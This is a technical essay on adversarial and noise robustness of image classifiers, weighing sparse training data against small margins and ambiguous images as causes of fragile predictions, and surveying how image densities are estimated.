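The experiment with dimmed and shifted digits at first seems to be the strongest evidence for the hypothesis. Reducing the contrast of the MNIST test digits by 30 per cent left the network's accuracy at 98.4 per cent but raised the attack's success rate from 9.7 to 82 per cent, even with a tighter limit on the attack to match the lower contrast. The training set contained no digits like these, so they seem to be clear examples of good pictures in a region where training data are sparse.

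But the digits' distances to the training data, which were supposed to predict vulnerability, barely changed when the change in contrast made the digits more than eight times as vulnerable. The team found the differences in distance too small to detect such digits reliably. Either distance in feature space misses the kind of unfamiliarity that matters, or something else made these digits vulnerable.

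I think the published numbers point fairly clearly to something else.

An attack can lighten the black background of a digit, and if the contrast has been lowered or grey has been added, the attack starts from a background that is already lighter. The third column below gives the new background value plus the attack's limit, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the digits | Limit on the attack | Lightest background within reach | Attack success |
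|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| Contrast × 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| Contrast × 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| Contrast × 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| Contrast × 0.9, plus 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| Contrast × 0.8, plus 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| Contrast × 0.7, plus 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

The success rate rises with the value in the third column, whatever the mix of contrast and added grey. The six results where the team kept the limit at 0.30 fit the same order. The network had trained against attacks that could lighten a black background to 0.30, and it seems to fail once the background is slightly lighter than that.

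Ford and colleagues provide a likely reason. An MNIST network can resist small attacks by treating every pixel below some threshold as black and every pixel above it as white. They cite earlier work which found that an adversarially trained MNIST network from the same source appears to do this. Such a network is safe until an attack is large enough to push background pixels over the threshold.

In a sense, this is still a gap in the training data, because the network never trained on backgrounds lighter than 0.30. But the attacked copies are what fall in the gap, and the training data may cover the clean digits well. The result is therefore closer to the old idea about altered pictures than to the claim about fragile images.

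Ford and colleagues also found that adversarial training on MNIST doesn't protect against random noise. Under Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.3, an ordinary network labelled 96.9 per cent of the digits correctly, and the adversarially trained one only 78.2 per cent. So a network can become more resistant to attacks but less resistant to noise, at least on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, however, pictures with an adversarial error close by also tend to tolerate less noise. The CIFAR-10 trend with distance from the training data may well hold for random noise too, but neither team plotted flip rates against that distance.

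### Changing density without adding examples

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered whole datasets in ways that kept the meaning of every picture, then trained new networks on them. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed about the same, but accuracy under attack changed a lot. In one case they rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white. With a training method that gives provable guarantees, 3.0 per cent of the rounded test digits had no guarantee of a correct label under attack, compared with 37.7 per cent of the originals.

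The two training sets contain the same digits in the same numbers, so a 7 with an unusual crossbar is equally rare in both. A shortage of particular kinds of example therefore can't explain the difference. The cause could be density over pixels, which rounding changes drastically, or simply that black and white pixels are harder to confuse than greys.

Pang and co-workers, whose work Xiong and colleagues summarise, changed the training procedure so that the features of each class cluster tightly around a centre. This made networks more robust to attacks. Pang and co-workers explained the gain much as the under-training view would, by saying that sparse features keep a network from learning reliable boundaries. But they raised the density in feature space without adding any images. Here too, if the gain came from density, it came from the density of features, which the network can change,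 and not from the supply of training data.

Some of the evidence in the survey is also circular. Naseer and co-workers reported that differences in density between classes predict differences in robustness better than the number of examples per class does. But they identified low-density classes by finding which ones a small perturbation could cause a model to misclassify. Fragile classes therefore have low density by definition, so the result can't show that low density causes fragility.

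### Rare, atypical and memorised examples

In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) scored images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with five methods, each based on a different idea of what makes an example well represented. One method measures how far an attack has to move an image to change the network's prediction, and another measures how much separately trained networks agree about the image. All five scores were highly correlated.

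The toy model predicts this kind of correlation, because a poorly located boundary produces both short distances and disagreement. The attack distance is closely related to the flip rate when the boundary is roughly flat. The word "represented" is the weak point, because the scores describe how trained networks behave on a picture, and none of them counts how many similar pictures the training set contains. A blurred photograph that could show either a cat or a dog would probably score badly on all five, even if the training set were full of blurred cats and dogs.

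The pictures with the worst scores are a mixed group. Among the MNIST digits labelled "3", one outlier is a mislabelled 9. Many of the poorly represented "shirts" in Fashion-MNIST belong with the T-shirts or dresses. More data of the same kind wouldn't help much with either problem. But Carlini and colleagues could also use the scores to pick out uncommon variants of a class, which are valid pictures with few similar examples. The hypothesis is about these variants, so the case for it depends on what share of the outliers they make up, and we can't tell that from the correlation between the scores.

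Research on memorisation gets closer to counting relatives. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that if a dataset has a long tail of rare kinds of example, a learner needs to memorise some of them to reach the best possible accuracy. The amount of memorisation for a training picture $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[f(x)=y \mid x \text{ in the training set}] - \Pr[f(x)=y \mid x \text{ left out}],$$

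where the probabilities are over many training runs. A value near 1 means that networks label the picture correctly only if they have trained on that very picture, so the rest of the training set gives them almost no help with it.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) by training thousands of networks, each on a random part of the data. Leaving out the highly memorised pictures lowered accuracy on new pictures more than leaving out the same number of random ones. So at least some memorised pictures are the only useful examples of their kind, not just labelling mistakes. This is probably the best support for the hypothesis's premise that standard datasets contain pictures with hardly any similar examples. It doesn't show that such pictures are fragile, because the experiments didn't use random noise or attacks and didn't estimate density.

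Curvature could connect memorisation to noise. Training lowers a number called the loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. If $L(x)$ is the loss at a picture and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels, then for weak noise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\delta)\big] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H).$$

The slope of the loss averages out because noise is as likely to move up the slope as down it. The total curvature, $\operatorname{tr}(H)$, therefore determines how much weak random noise raises the loss on average. An image can have high curvature without any flips if the correct label starts with a large enough lead, so curvature is related to the flip rate but can't replace it.

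Garg, Ravikumar and Roy measured the curvature of the loss around training pictures in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023). The pictures with the highest curvature tended to be atypical, mislabelled or in conflict with other pictures, and the curvature scores were similar to Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. This fits the claim that networks are less stable around rare examples. However, the high-curvature group included duplicate pictures with different labels. Each of these has an exact match in the training set, so the problem is the contradictory labels rather than a lack of similar examples.

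Fragile images may also have low density in feature space. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) ranks CIFAR pictures by density in a network's features. The highest-density pictures have a well-defined object that fills much of the frame. The lowest-density pictures include a car with its bonnet open and aeroplanes against a green sky. Han and colleagues found that the most stable CIFAR-10 pictures have an object that stands out clearly, so they seem similar to the high-density pictures in this ranking. But nobody appears to have compared flip rates and feature densities on the same pictures, and a large, clear object would make a picture easier to classify even if such pictures were rare.

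### A sparse tail, or sparse coverage almost everywhere?

Most of the arguments above assume that the training data cover most pictures well and a minority badly. Ford and colleagues have results that bear on this assumption. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, using six noise strengths, and tested each network at the strength it was trained on. The networks went through the training set 200 times, with fresh noise on every picture each time, so they couldn't memorize the noise.

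| Sigma | Accuracy on noisy training pictures | Accuracy on noisy test pictures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00625 | 100% | 96.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.0125 | 100% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% | 9.6 |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 22.4 |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% | 37.2 |

At a sigma of 0.15, the network labels noisy copies of its training pictures almost perfectly but gets more than a fifth of the noisy copies of test pictures wrong. So a network of this size can keep its labels stable around 50,000 different pictures, but it fails to carry that stability over to new ones, as one would expect if it had too few training examples.

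The network may instead recognise each training picture individually through the noise and recall its label, without needing to see that it shows a cat. The 99.9 per cent figure would then be weak evidence that noise of this strength leaves enough visible detail to identify cats in general. If too little detail remains, more training pictures won't close the gap completely.

Even on the favourable reading, the result doesn't suggest a sparse tail. An error rate of 22.5 per cent means that the network misclassifies at least 22.5 per cent of the test pictures at least some of the time, and the share is that low only if it gets each of them wrong every time. Ford and colleagues' count of errors around each picture also suggests that a large share of the test set is affected. If sparse coverage is the cause, coverage is too sparse for many ordinary pictures. A tail is more plausible under weak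 noise, since raising sigma from 0.00625 to 0.025 adds only 1.2 percentage points of error.

Huan Zhang's team also lean towards the view that training data are sparse almost everywhere. They estimate that about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures lie in blind spots. They conclude that no practical amount of data could cover all the blind spots in datasets like ImageNet. However, their estimate seems to come from the share of pictures they could attack rather than from a separate measure of coverage.

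This version also has some theory behind it. Xiong and colleagues report a proof by Schmidt and colleagues for linear classifiers on simple artificial data, in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. The number of examples needed for good accuracy on clean data doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the number needed to resist attacks grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. The shortage affects the whole dataset and has nothing to do with rare examples. It also depends on the type of data. For an artificial distribution of on-or-off values, the extra examples are no longer needed once the classifier is allowed to be non-linear. Ford and colleagues noted that the result resembles the gap they found between training and test accuracy, but the proof is about attacks, not random noise.

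In their ImageNet results, by contrast, the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks as the noise gets stronger. As sigma rises from 0.1 to 0.8, accuracy falls from 89.0 to 65.2 per cent on noisy training pictures and from 73.9 to 54.0 per cent on noisy test pictures, so the gap shrinks from about 15 points to 11. Most of the damage from stronger noise therefore also affects pictures that the network has trained on, and a lack of similar examples is a poor explanation for that. The noise may hide too much of the picture, or the network may be too small to learn so many noisy pictures. But ImageNet has over 20 times as many training pictures as CIFAR-10, so a supporter of the hypothesis could reply that more data have closed the extra gap, as the hypothesis predicts. The comparison can't settle this, because the networks and picture sizes differ too.

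If coverage is sparse almost everywhere, rather than only in a tail, the hypothesis could be right about the cause of fragility but wrong about where fragile images lie. Suppose that every picture in a test set had the same true margin of 0.3 and the same 25 nearby examples. Under the toy model with independent boundary errors, a single network would have a flip rate above 10 per cent on about 18 per cent of the pictures and below 0.135 per cent on half of them. The two groups would differ only in where the network's boundary happened to fall. More data would stabilise nearly all of the fragile images, even though their density would be no lower than that of the steady ones.

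## The case that distance to the decision boundary and ambiguous images explain fragility

A prediction can be fragile even when the decision boundary is exactly where it should be. Some small, fluffy dogs look much like cats, so a photograph of one lies close to any sensible boundary between the two classes. More training photographs of such dogs would locate the boundary more precisely, but they wouldn't move this photograph away from it. On this view, the margin (an image's distance to the boundary) explains the flip rate, and it can be small even where training data are plentiful.

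### From flip rate to margin

The flat-boundary formula from the panda example takes only a few steps to derive. Let $u$ be the arrow of length one that points from the picture straight at the boundary, which lies at distance $d$. Noise $\delta$ carries the picture across the boundary when its component along the arrow, $u\cdot\delta$, exceeds $d$. This component is a weighted sum of independent bell-curve draws, so it also follows a bell curve. Its variance is $\sigma^2(u_1^2+\dots+u_n^2)$, which equals $\sigma^2$ because the arrow has length one. Therefore

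$$\mu = \Pr[u\cdot\delta > d] = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the noise error rate of a correctly labelled picture, and so also its flip rate.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1 per cent error rate under noise with a sigma of 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23 from the clean picture. Typical noise of this strength has a length of about 0.17 in three dimensions, but 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is therefore more than 20 times as far from the clean picture as the nearest error.

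Real boundaries aren't exactly flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the sigma at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of the noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. The results were mostly close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. However, each point in their comparison is the median of 50 pictures, which hides some of the scatter, and the attack searched only up to a distance of 1.

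For one CIFAR-10 picture, Ford and colleagues found that the network misclassified about 1.7 per cent of noisy copies at a sigma of 0.05. The formula then gives a distance of 0.106 from the clean picture to the boundary, and the attack found an error at 0.12. They also averaged many of these misclassified copies. The average was only 0.33 from the clean picture, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy, and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels whatever differs between the errors and leaves what they share, which here was a push towards the boundary.

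The fit is looser for the picture that sometimes became a "frog". An error rate of 0.21 per cent at a sigma of 0.04 implies a distance of 0.115, and the attack found an error at 0.159. (Ford and colleagues print a prediction of 0.081, which would need an error rate of 2.1 per cent, so one of their two numbers is probably a misprint.)

### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. The oldest result of this kind, called isoperimetric, is that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest possible fence. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability under a bell-shaped cloud of points. Let $E$ be the set of all points that the network mislabels, and let $\mu$, which must be below one half, be the share of noisy copies that fall in $E$. The median distance $\varepsilon^*$ from a noisy copy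 to the nearest point of $E$ then satisfies

$$\varepsilon^* \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The two sides are equal when $E$ is everything on one side of a flat boundary. No other shape keeps the errors farther from the typical noisy copy.

If any classifier gets 1 per cent of the noisy copies wrong at a sigma of 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for five networks and found it was close to this limit.

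But the theorem doesn't bound the margin of the clean picture. A classifier could be wrong only at points more than 5.71 away from a particular CIFAR-10 picture. At a sigma of 0.1, the lengths of the noise have a mean of about 5.54 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so about 1 per cent of the noisy copies would be wrong. A typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, yet the clean picture's margin would be 5.71 instead of 0.23. A trained network is unlikely to have a boundary like this, but inferring the margin from the flip rate still depends on how flat real boundaries are, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

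### Random noise and attacks in many dimensions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how far an image has to move in a random direction before its label changes. Only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of such a movement points towards the decision boundary, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions, so the image has to move about $\sqrt{n}$ times its distance to the boundary, or 55 times for CIFAR-10.

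Their proof also covers curved boundaries, but only if the curvature is very small. For CIFAR-10, a ball whose radius is at least 15,000 times the margin must fit against the boundary on either side. With a margin of 0.23, the radius would have to exceed 3,500, while the two most distant possible images are only 55 apart, so the boundary must be practically flat everywhere. Fawzi and colleagues still found the estimate accurate for deep networks, so it seems to hold under much milder conditions than the proof requires.

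They also considered an attacker who can choose the best perturbation, but only within $m$ randomly selected directions. The distance then falls to about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the margin. With 1 per cent of the directions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times the margin, however many pixels the picture has.

High dimension protects images near the decision boundary from random noise only if the total length of the noise vector is fixed. If the noise has a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel, the flip rate depends only on $d/\sigma$, where $d$ is the distance to the boundary.

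*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* gives two theoretical examples. In the first, the decision boundary is flat, and both a point's margin (its distance to the boundary) and the length of the noise are fixed. The chance that random noise pushes the point across the boundary then falls exponentially as the dimension grows. In the second, the typical margin shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and random noise keeps a constant chance of changing the label. Random noise therefore mainly affects images whose margin is tiny compared with the length of the noise.

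### Small margins where data are plentiful

In the toy model of a misplaced boundary, a picture with a true margin of 0.3 and 25 nearby training examples has the same mean flip rate at a sigma of 0.1, 5.6 per cent, as a picture with a true margin of 0.16 and 10,000 nearby examples.

| | Sparse data | Plentiful data, narrow margin |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Nearby training examples | 25 | 10,000 |
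| Mean flip rate | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Flip rates of individual retrained networks | half below 0.135%, about 18% of them above 10% | 95% of them between 3.6% and 8.0% |
| Chance that two retrained networks disagree on the clean picture | 12.5% | practically zero |
| Flip rate with unlimited data | 0.135% | 5.5% |

A flip rate measured on a single network can't distinguish the two images. Retraining on fresh samples could, because predictions on the second image would be moderately fragile for nearly all networks.

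Measuring density may not help either. Suppose two equally common classes vary along a single dimension, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If their centres are 4 units apart, the ideal boundary is midway between them, where the density is 27 per cent of that at either centre. Points near the boundary then have low density and a high flip rate, even if billions of examples have fixed the boundary exactly. Fragile images could therefore lie in low-density regions even if a lack of training data isn't what makes them fragile.

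If the centres are only 1 unit apart, the classes overlap so much that the boundary runs through the densest point of the distribution. The most fragile points then have the most training examples around them.

### Two spheres with no sparse region

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known as "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which no part of a class is sparser than any other. Each example is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on.

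A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. But an attack that moved points only along the surface of their own sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

An isoperimetric inequality again explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, which takes the place of sigma. If the network mislabels a share $\mu$ of the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

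$$-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With an error rate of one in ten million, this limit is 0.23.

Density is the same everywhere on a given sphere, so differences in density can't explain these errors, and nearby errors don't require a sparse region. The example is weaker evidence about fragile images, however, because Gilmer and colleagues measured attacks, and random points on the spheres are almost never misclassified.

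Uniform density doesn't guarantee good coverage either, since even 50 million points are spread thinly over a sphere in 500 dimensions. The amount of data mattered for a second, simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of a point after a rotation. This network makes no errors if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. Training found such a solution with an unlimited supply of fresh points, but with one million points it left 325 of the coefficients outside that range, even though the estimated error rate was only about $10^{-20}$. The errors in the coefficients average out for a random point because its length is spread over all 500 directions, but an attack can push the point towards the directions where the errors are worst.

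More data removed the errors in this case, which fits the under-training view if coverage is thin everywhere. But the first network was trained on 50 million points and still had errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the ellipsoid network from a perfect solution, further training introduced errors, because it lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

Real images may not behave like the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59. The errors of an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent lay at an average distance of only 1.3. Much larger margins are therefore geometrically possible on MNIST at about the same accuracy, so something other than geometry must make them small.

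### How much space natural images and network categories fill

Later theorems state that any classifier must have nearby errors as the number of dimensions grows, if the pictures of each class are spread widely enough. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked this condition on photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and on computer-generated images. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its pictures vary, and calculated the box's volume. For the seeds, the typical side of the box shrank from about 0.45 at a resolution of 32 × 32 to 0.05 at 96 × 96.

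With boxes this small, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a nearby error is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The volumes are rough estimates, because each seed class had only 300 original photographs and the rest were rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies. But they suggest that natural images are packed much more tightly than points on a sphere, so high dimension alone doesn't force their margins to be small.

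Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that attacks became easier at higher resolution, as measured by the mean squared change per pixel value, and they leave the cause open. For a seed classifier built on CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, the change needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the pictures fell from $1.74\times10^{-6}$ at 64 × 64 to $1.73\times10^{-7}$ at 400 × 400. But the number of pixel values grew 39-fold, so the straight-line distance rose from about 0.15 to 0.29. By the flat-boundary formula, a larger distance means fewer flips at the same sigma, so the result is not evidence that random noise would flip more labels at higher resolution.

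Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different reason for small margins, namely that a network's categories are far larger than human ones. They started from random noise images and adjusted the pixels until the network assigned a chosen class with over 90 per cent confidence. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images filled. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along their $j$-th main direction, the measure is

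$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This measure of dimension equals $k$ if the images vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, each class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. A region that fills almost the whole space comes close to nearly every image, including images of other classes.

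Across 18 networks, lower category dimension correlated with better resistance to attacks and with a larger distance from random images to the category. The method probably produces part of the second correlation. If a small change is enough to make a network classify a noise image as a cat, the resulting images stay close to the original noise, which varies in every direction, so their measured dimension is high.

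The finding could explain why margins are small in general, but it doesn't explain why one panda photograph has a smaller margin than another. A supporter of the under-training view could also point out that the training set contains no pictures resembling these noise images, so training never penalized the network for classifying them as cats.

### Ambiguous, crowded and mislabelled pictures

Ambiguity can explain why predictions for some pictures are more fragile than for others. If a network gives a picture a 55 per cent chance of being a cat and a 45 per cent chance of being a dog, the logit margin is $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. For a picture with chances of 95 and 5 per cent, it is 2.94. If the margin changes equally steeply around both pictures, the ambiguous one is about 15 times closer to the boundary. More training data won't resolve the ambiguity if people shown that picture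 would also split 55 to 45.

The most common problem in ImageNet is that a picture shows several things. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set, marking the objects that stand out at first sight. They found that 33.3 per cent of the pictures had more than one valid label, about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8 per cent of the pictures showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports similar shares for 625 of the classes, with about 40 per cent of pictures having several labels and 5 per cent having no correct one.

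One picture with the original label "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. According to Volkov and colleagues, the original label usually depended on the search query that retrieved the picture, not on what dominates the scene. Similar training pictures can therefore carry different labels. A network trained on many such pictures should give several classes similar scores, and a little noise could easily change which class scores highest. A flip from "computer mouse" to "keyboard" counts towards the flip rate even though both answers are right.

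A wrong label on a test picture can raise the picture's noise error rate, but not its flip rate. A wrong label in the training set can do more damage, because the network may bend its decision boundary to fit that label and leave correctly labelled pictures nearby with small margins.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, shows how strongly label problems affect error counts. All 66 supervised classifiers he compared got the same 1,892 ImageNet validation pictures wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the annotators, 61 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 per cent of the whole set. Another 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11 per cent were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

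The networks' predictions for these pictures are wrong by the official label, but many may be stable. On eight new random crops of each picture, the networks gave the official label only 0.7 per cent of the time. Guo's count is therefore a good reason not to treat a high noise error rate as fragility, but it doesn't show that predictions flip more often on mislabelled or crowded pictures. ImageNet has enough crowded pictures to explain many flips, if predictions do flip more often on them.

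CIFAR-10 has fewer problems of this kind. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected labels from many people for every CIFAR-10 test picture. By Guo's count, the most common human answer differs from the official label for only 0.8 per cent of the pictures. That is far too few to account for the one in ten pictures with flip rates above 1 per cent for a standard ResNet-18 under weak noise. Ambiguity is a better candidate than mislabelling, because people can disagree about a picture even when most of them choose the official label.

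*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used the same human labels and found that people tend to be less certain about the pictures that networks misclassify. The pattern was stronger for more accurate networks. As networks improve, their remaining errors apparently concentrate more on pictures that people also find hard, which fits the boundary view. However, this evidence concerns errors on clean pictures, and a network can misclassify a picture that isn't close to a boundary.

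Peterson and colleagues also trained networks on the full spread of human answers for each picture instead of a single label. This made the networks more resistant to attacks, so changing the labels can improve robustness without any new pictures. But the result fits both views, because the spread of answers shows which pictures are ambiguous and also provides more information per picture, which could partly make up for a shortage of examples.

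### Why some margins are small

The half-space relation only converts a flip rate into a distance from the learned boundary, so it doesn't explain why the boundary lies so close to certain images. If sparse data put the boundary in the wrong place, the distance will be small and the formula will fit just as well. The close agreement that Ford and colleagues found between flip rates and margins is therefore not evidence against under-training.

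Whether an image is ambiguous to a network can depend on the training data. One ImageNet picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a different snake that looks nearly identical to a non-expert. A network trained on few examples of each might put both snakes close to the decision boundary, while one trained on thousands of correctly labelled examples might learn to use small differences that most people miss. The prediction for this picture would then no longer be fragile, although annotators would find the picture as hard to label as before. More examples wouldn't help with a photograph too blurred to show those differences.

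Both explanations can apply to the same picture. In the toy model, a picture with a true margin of 0.2 and 100 nearby examples has a mean flip rate of about 7 per cent at a sigma of 0.1. With unlimited data, the rate would fall to 2.3 per cent. About a third of the flips would therefore remain because the picture is close to the ideal boundary, and the other two thirds come from uncertainty about where that boundary is.

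## How the probability density of a natural image is estimated

Checking whether fragile images have lower density than steady ones requires an estimate of each image's density. For a single measurement such as height, density can be estimated by counting the people in a sample whose heights fall within a narrow interval.

The same method fails for images because an image usually has no close neighbours. A grey picture of 64 × 64 pixels is a point in 4,096 dimensions. Halving the width of an interval halves the expected count, but halving the sides of a box in 4,096 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{4096}$, or about $10^{1233}$. If pictures were spread evenly over pixel space, a box containing one picture in a thousand would have to span 99.8 per cent of the brightness range of every pixel. Real photographs are packed far more tightly, but a box small enough to hold only similar pictures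 usually contains only the picture at its centre, even with more than a million photographs in the dataset.

Researchers estimate the density by fitting a neural network that applies what it learns from some images to others. The estimate depends on both the data and the assumptions built into the network.

### The normalising constant

A network can easily assign a picture $x$ a single number $U(x)$, called an energy, that is low for probable pictures. Turning energies into a density takes one more step:

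$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-U(x)}\,dx.$$

The normalising constant $Z$ makes the total probability equal to one. Without it, training could raise the density of every training picture by lowering the energy everywhere. But computing $Z$ means adding up contributions from all possible pictures. Even for pictures of 4096 pixels that can each be only black or white, the sum has $2^{4096}$ terms. One can follow the slope of the training objective without computing $Z$, but, as *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) explains, this requires samples from the model's own distribution, and drawing exact samples is also infeasible.

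$Z$ is the same for every image, so it cancels in the ratio of two images' densities under the same model. A study of fragile images needs only such comparisons. The difficulty is training a model whose energy differences are accurate.

### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model predicts the pixel values one at a time in a fixed order, each from those before it. The probability of the picture is the product of the predictions, so the logarithms add up:

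$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Each prediction is a list of 256 probabilities, one for each brightness step, that add up to one. The product is then normalised automatically.

Suppose the model gives the correct value of each pixel a probability of 1/2 in a picture of a white wall and 1/64 in a picture of foliage. The negative log-probability is then 1 bit per pixel for the wall and 6 for the foliage. Over 4,096 pixels the difference is 20,480 bits, which makes the wall about $10^{6165}$ times as probable.

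These are probabilities of exact brightness values rather than densities. If the density is constant within each brightness step, the two differ by a factor of 256 per pixel value, which adds 8 bits per dimension.

### Normalising flows

A normalising flow learns an invertible map $g$ from images $x$ to points $z = g(x)$, which it models as Gaussian with known density $p_0$. The change-of-variables rule then gives the log-density of an image as $\log p(x) = \log p_0(g(x)) + \log\left|\det J_g(x)\right|$, where $J_g$ is the Jacobian of $g$.

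For heights with a mean of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10, the map to the standard bell curve would be $z = (x-170)/10$. The density at 170 is the curve's density at its centre, 0.399, multiplied by the map's slope, 1/10, which gives 0.0399 per centimetre. For pictures, the slope becomes the determinant of the Jacobian $J_g$, a table of how much each output changes with each pixel value.

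A reversible map doesn't create or destroy probability, so a flow is also normalised exactly. But a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, and finding the determinant of a general 12,288 × 12,288 matrix takes a lot of computation. Designers therefore build flows from steps whose determinants are easy to compute, which limits the choice of network.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models are best known as image generators. During training, one adds Gaussian noise of variance $t = \sigma^2$ to a clean picture $x$, and the network has to estimate $x$ from the noisy copy $y$. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is $\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$, the average of all clean pictures that could have produced $y$, weighted by how likely each is. This estimate also gives the slope of the log density:

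$$\nabla_y \log p(y\mid t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]-y}{t}.$$

The formula can be checked in one dimension. If clean values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate of the clean value is $y/(1+t)$, and the formula gives a slope of $-y/(1+t)$. The noisy values follow a bell curve with variance $1+t$, whose log density has the same slope. $Z$ does not affect the slope because it is a constant.

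Adding up the results of denoising over all noise levels gives the density itself. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, set out the identity, which for a very large maximum variance $t_{\max}$ is

$$-\log p(x) = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\,t_{\max}) - \int_0^{t_{\max}} \Big(td - \mathbb{E}_y\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]\rVert^2\Big)\frac{dt}{2t^2}.$$

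The term $td$ is the expected squared length of the noise, and the term after it is the squared error that remains after denoising. A picture therefore has a high density if a denoiser can remove most of the noise from it. A real network leaves a larger error than the ideal denoiser, so in practice the formula gives an upper bound on $-\log p(x)$.

Another method follows the picture along a fixed path to pure noise and treats the path as a flow. The choice of method can change the result by up to 0.5 bits per dimension. Both methods are slow because they run the network at many noise levels for every picture.

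### Densities from a self-supervised encoder

Self-supervised encoders learn features without labels. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is trained to predict the features of one altered version of a picture from those of another. A second training goal spreads out the features of different pictures, because otherwise the network could satisfy the first goal by giving every picture the same features. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues argue in *Gaussian Embeddings* (2025) that an encoder can achieve this spread only by learning the density of the data.

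For example, an encoder that spreads people's heights evenly between 0 and 1 maps each height to its percentile rank. The slope of this map at each height is the probability density there, so the map is steep around 170 centimetres, where many people have similar heights, and nearly flat around 210, where there are few people.

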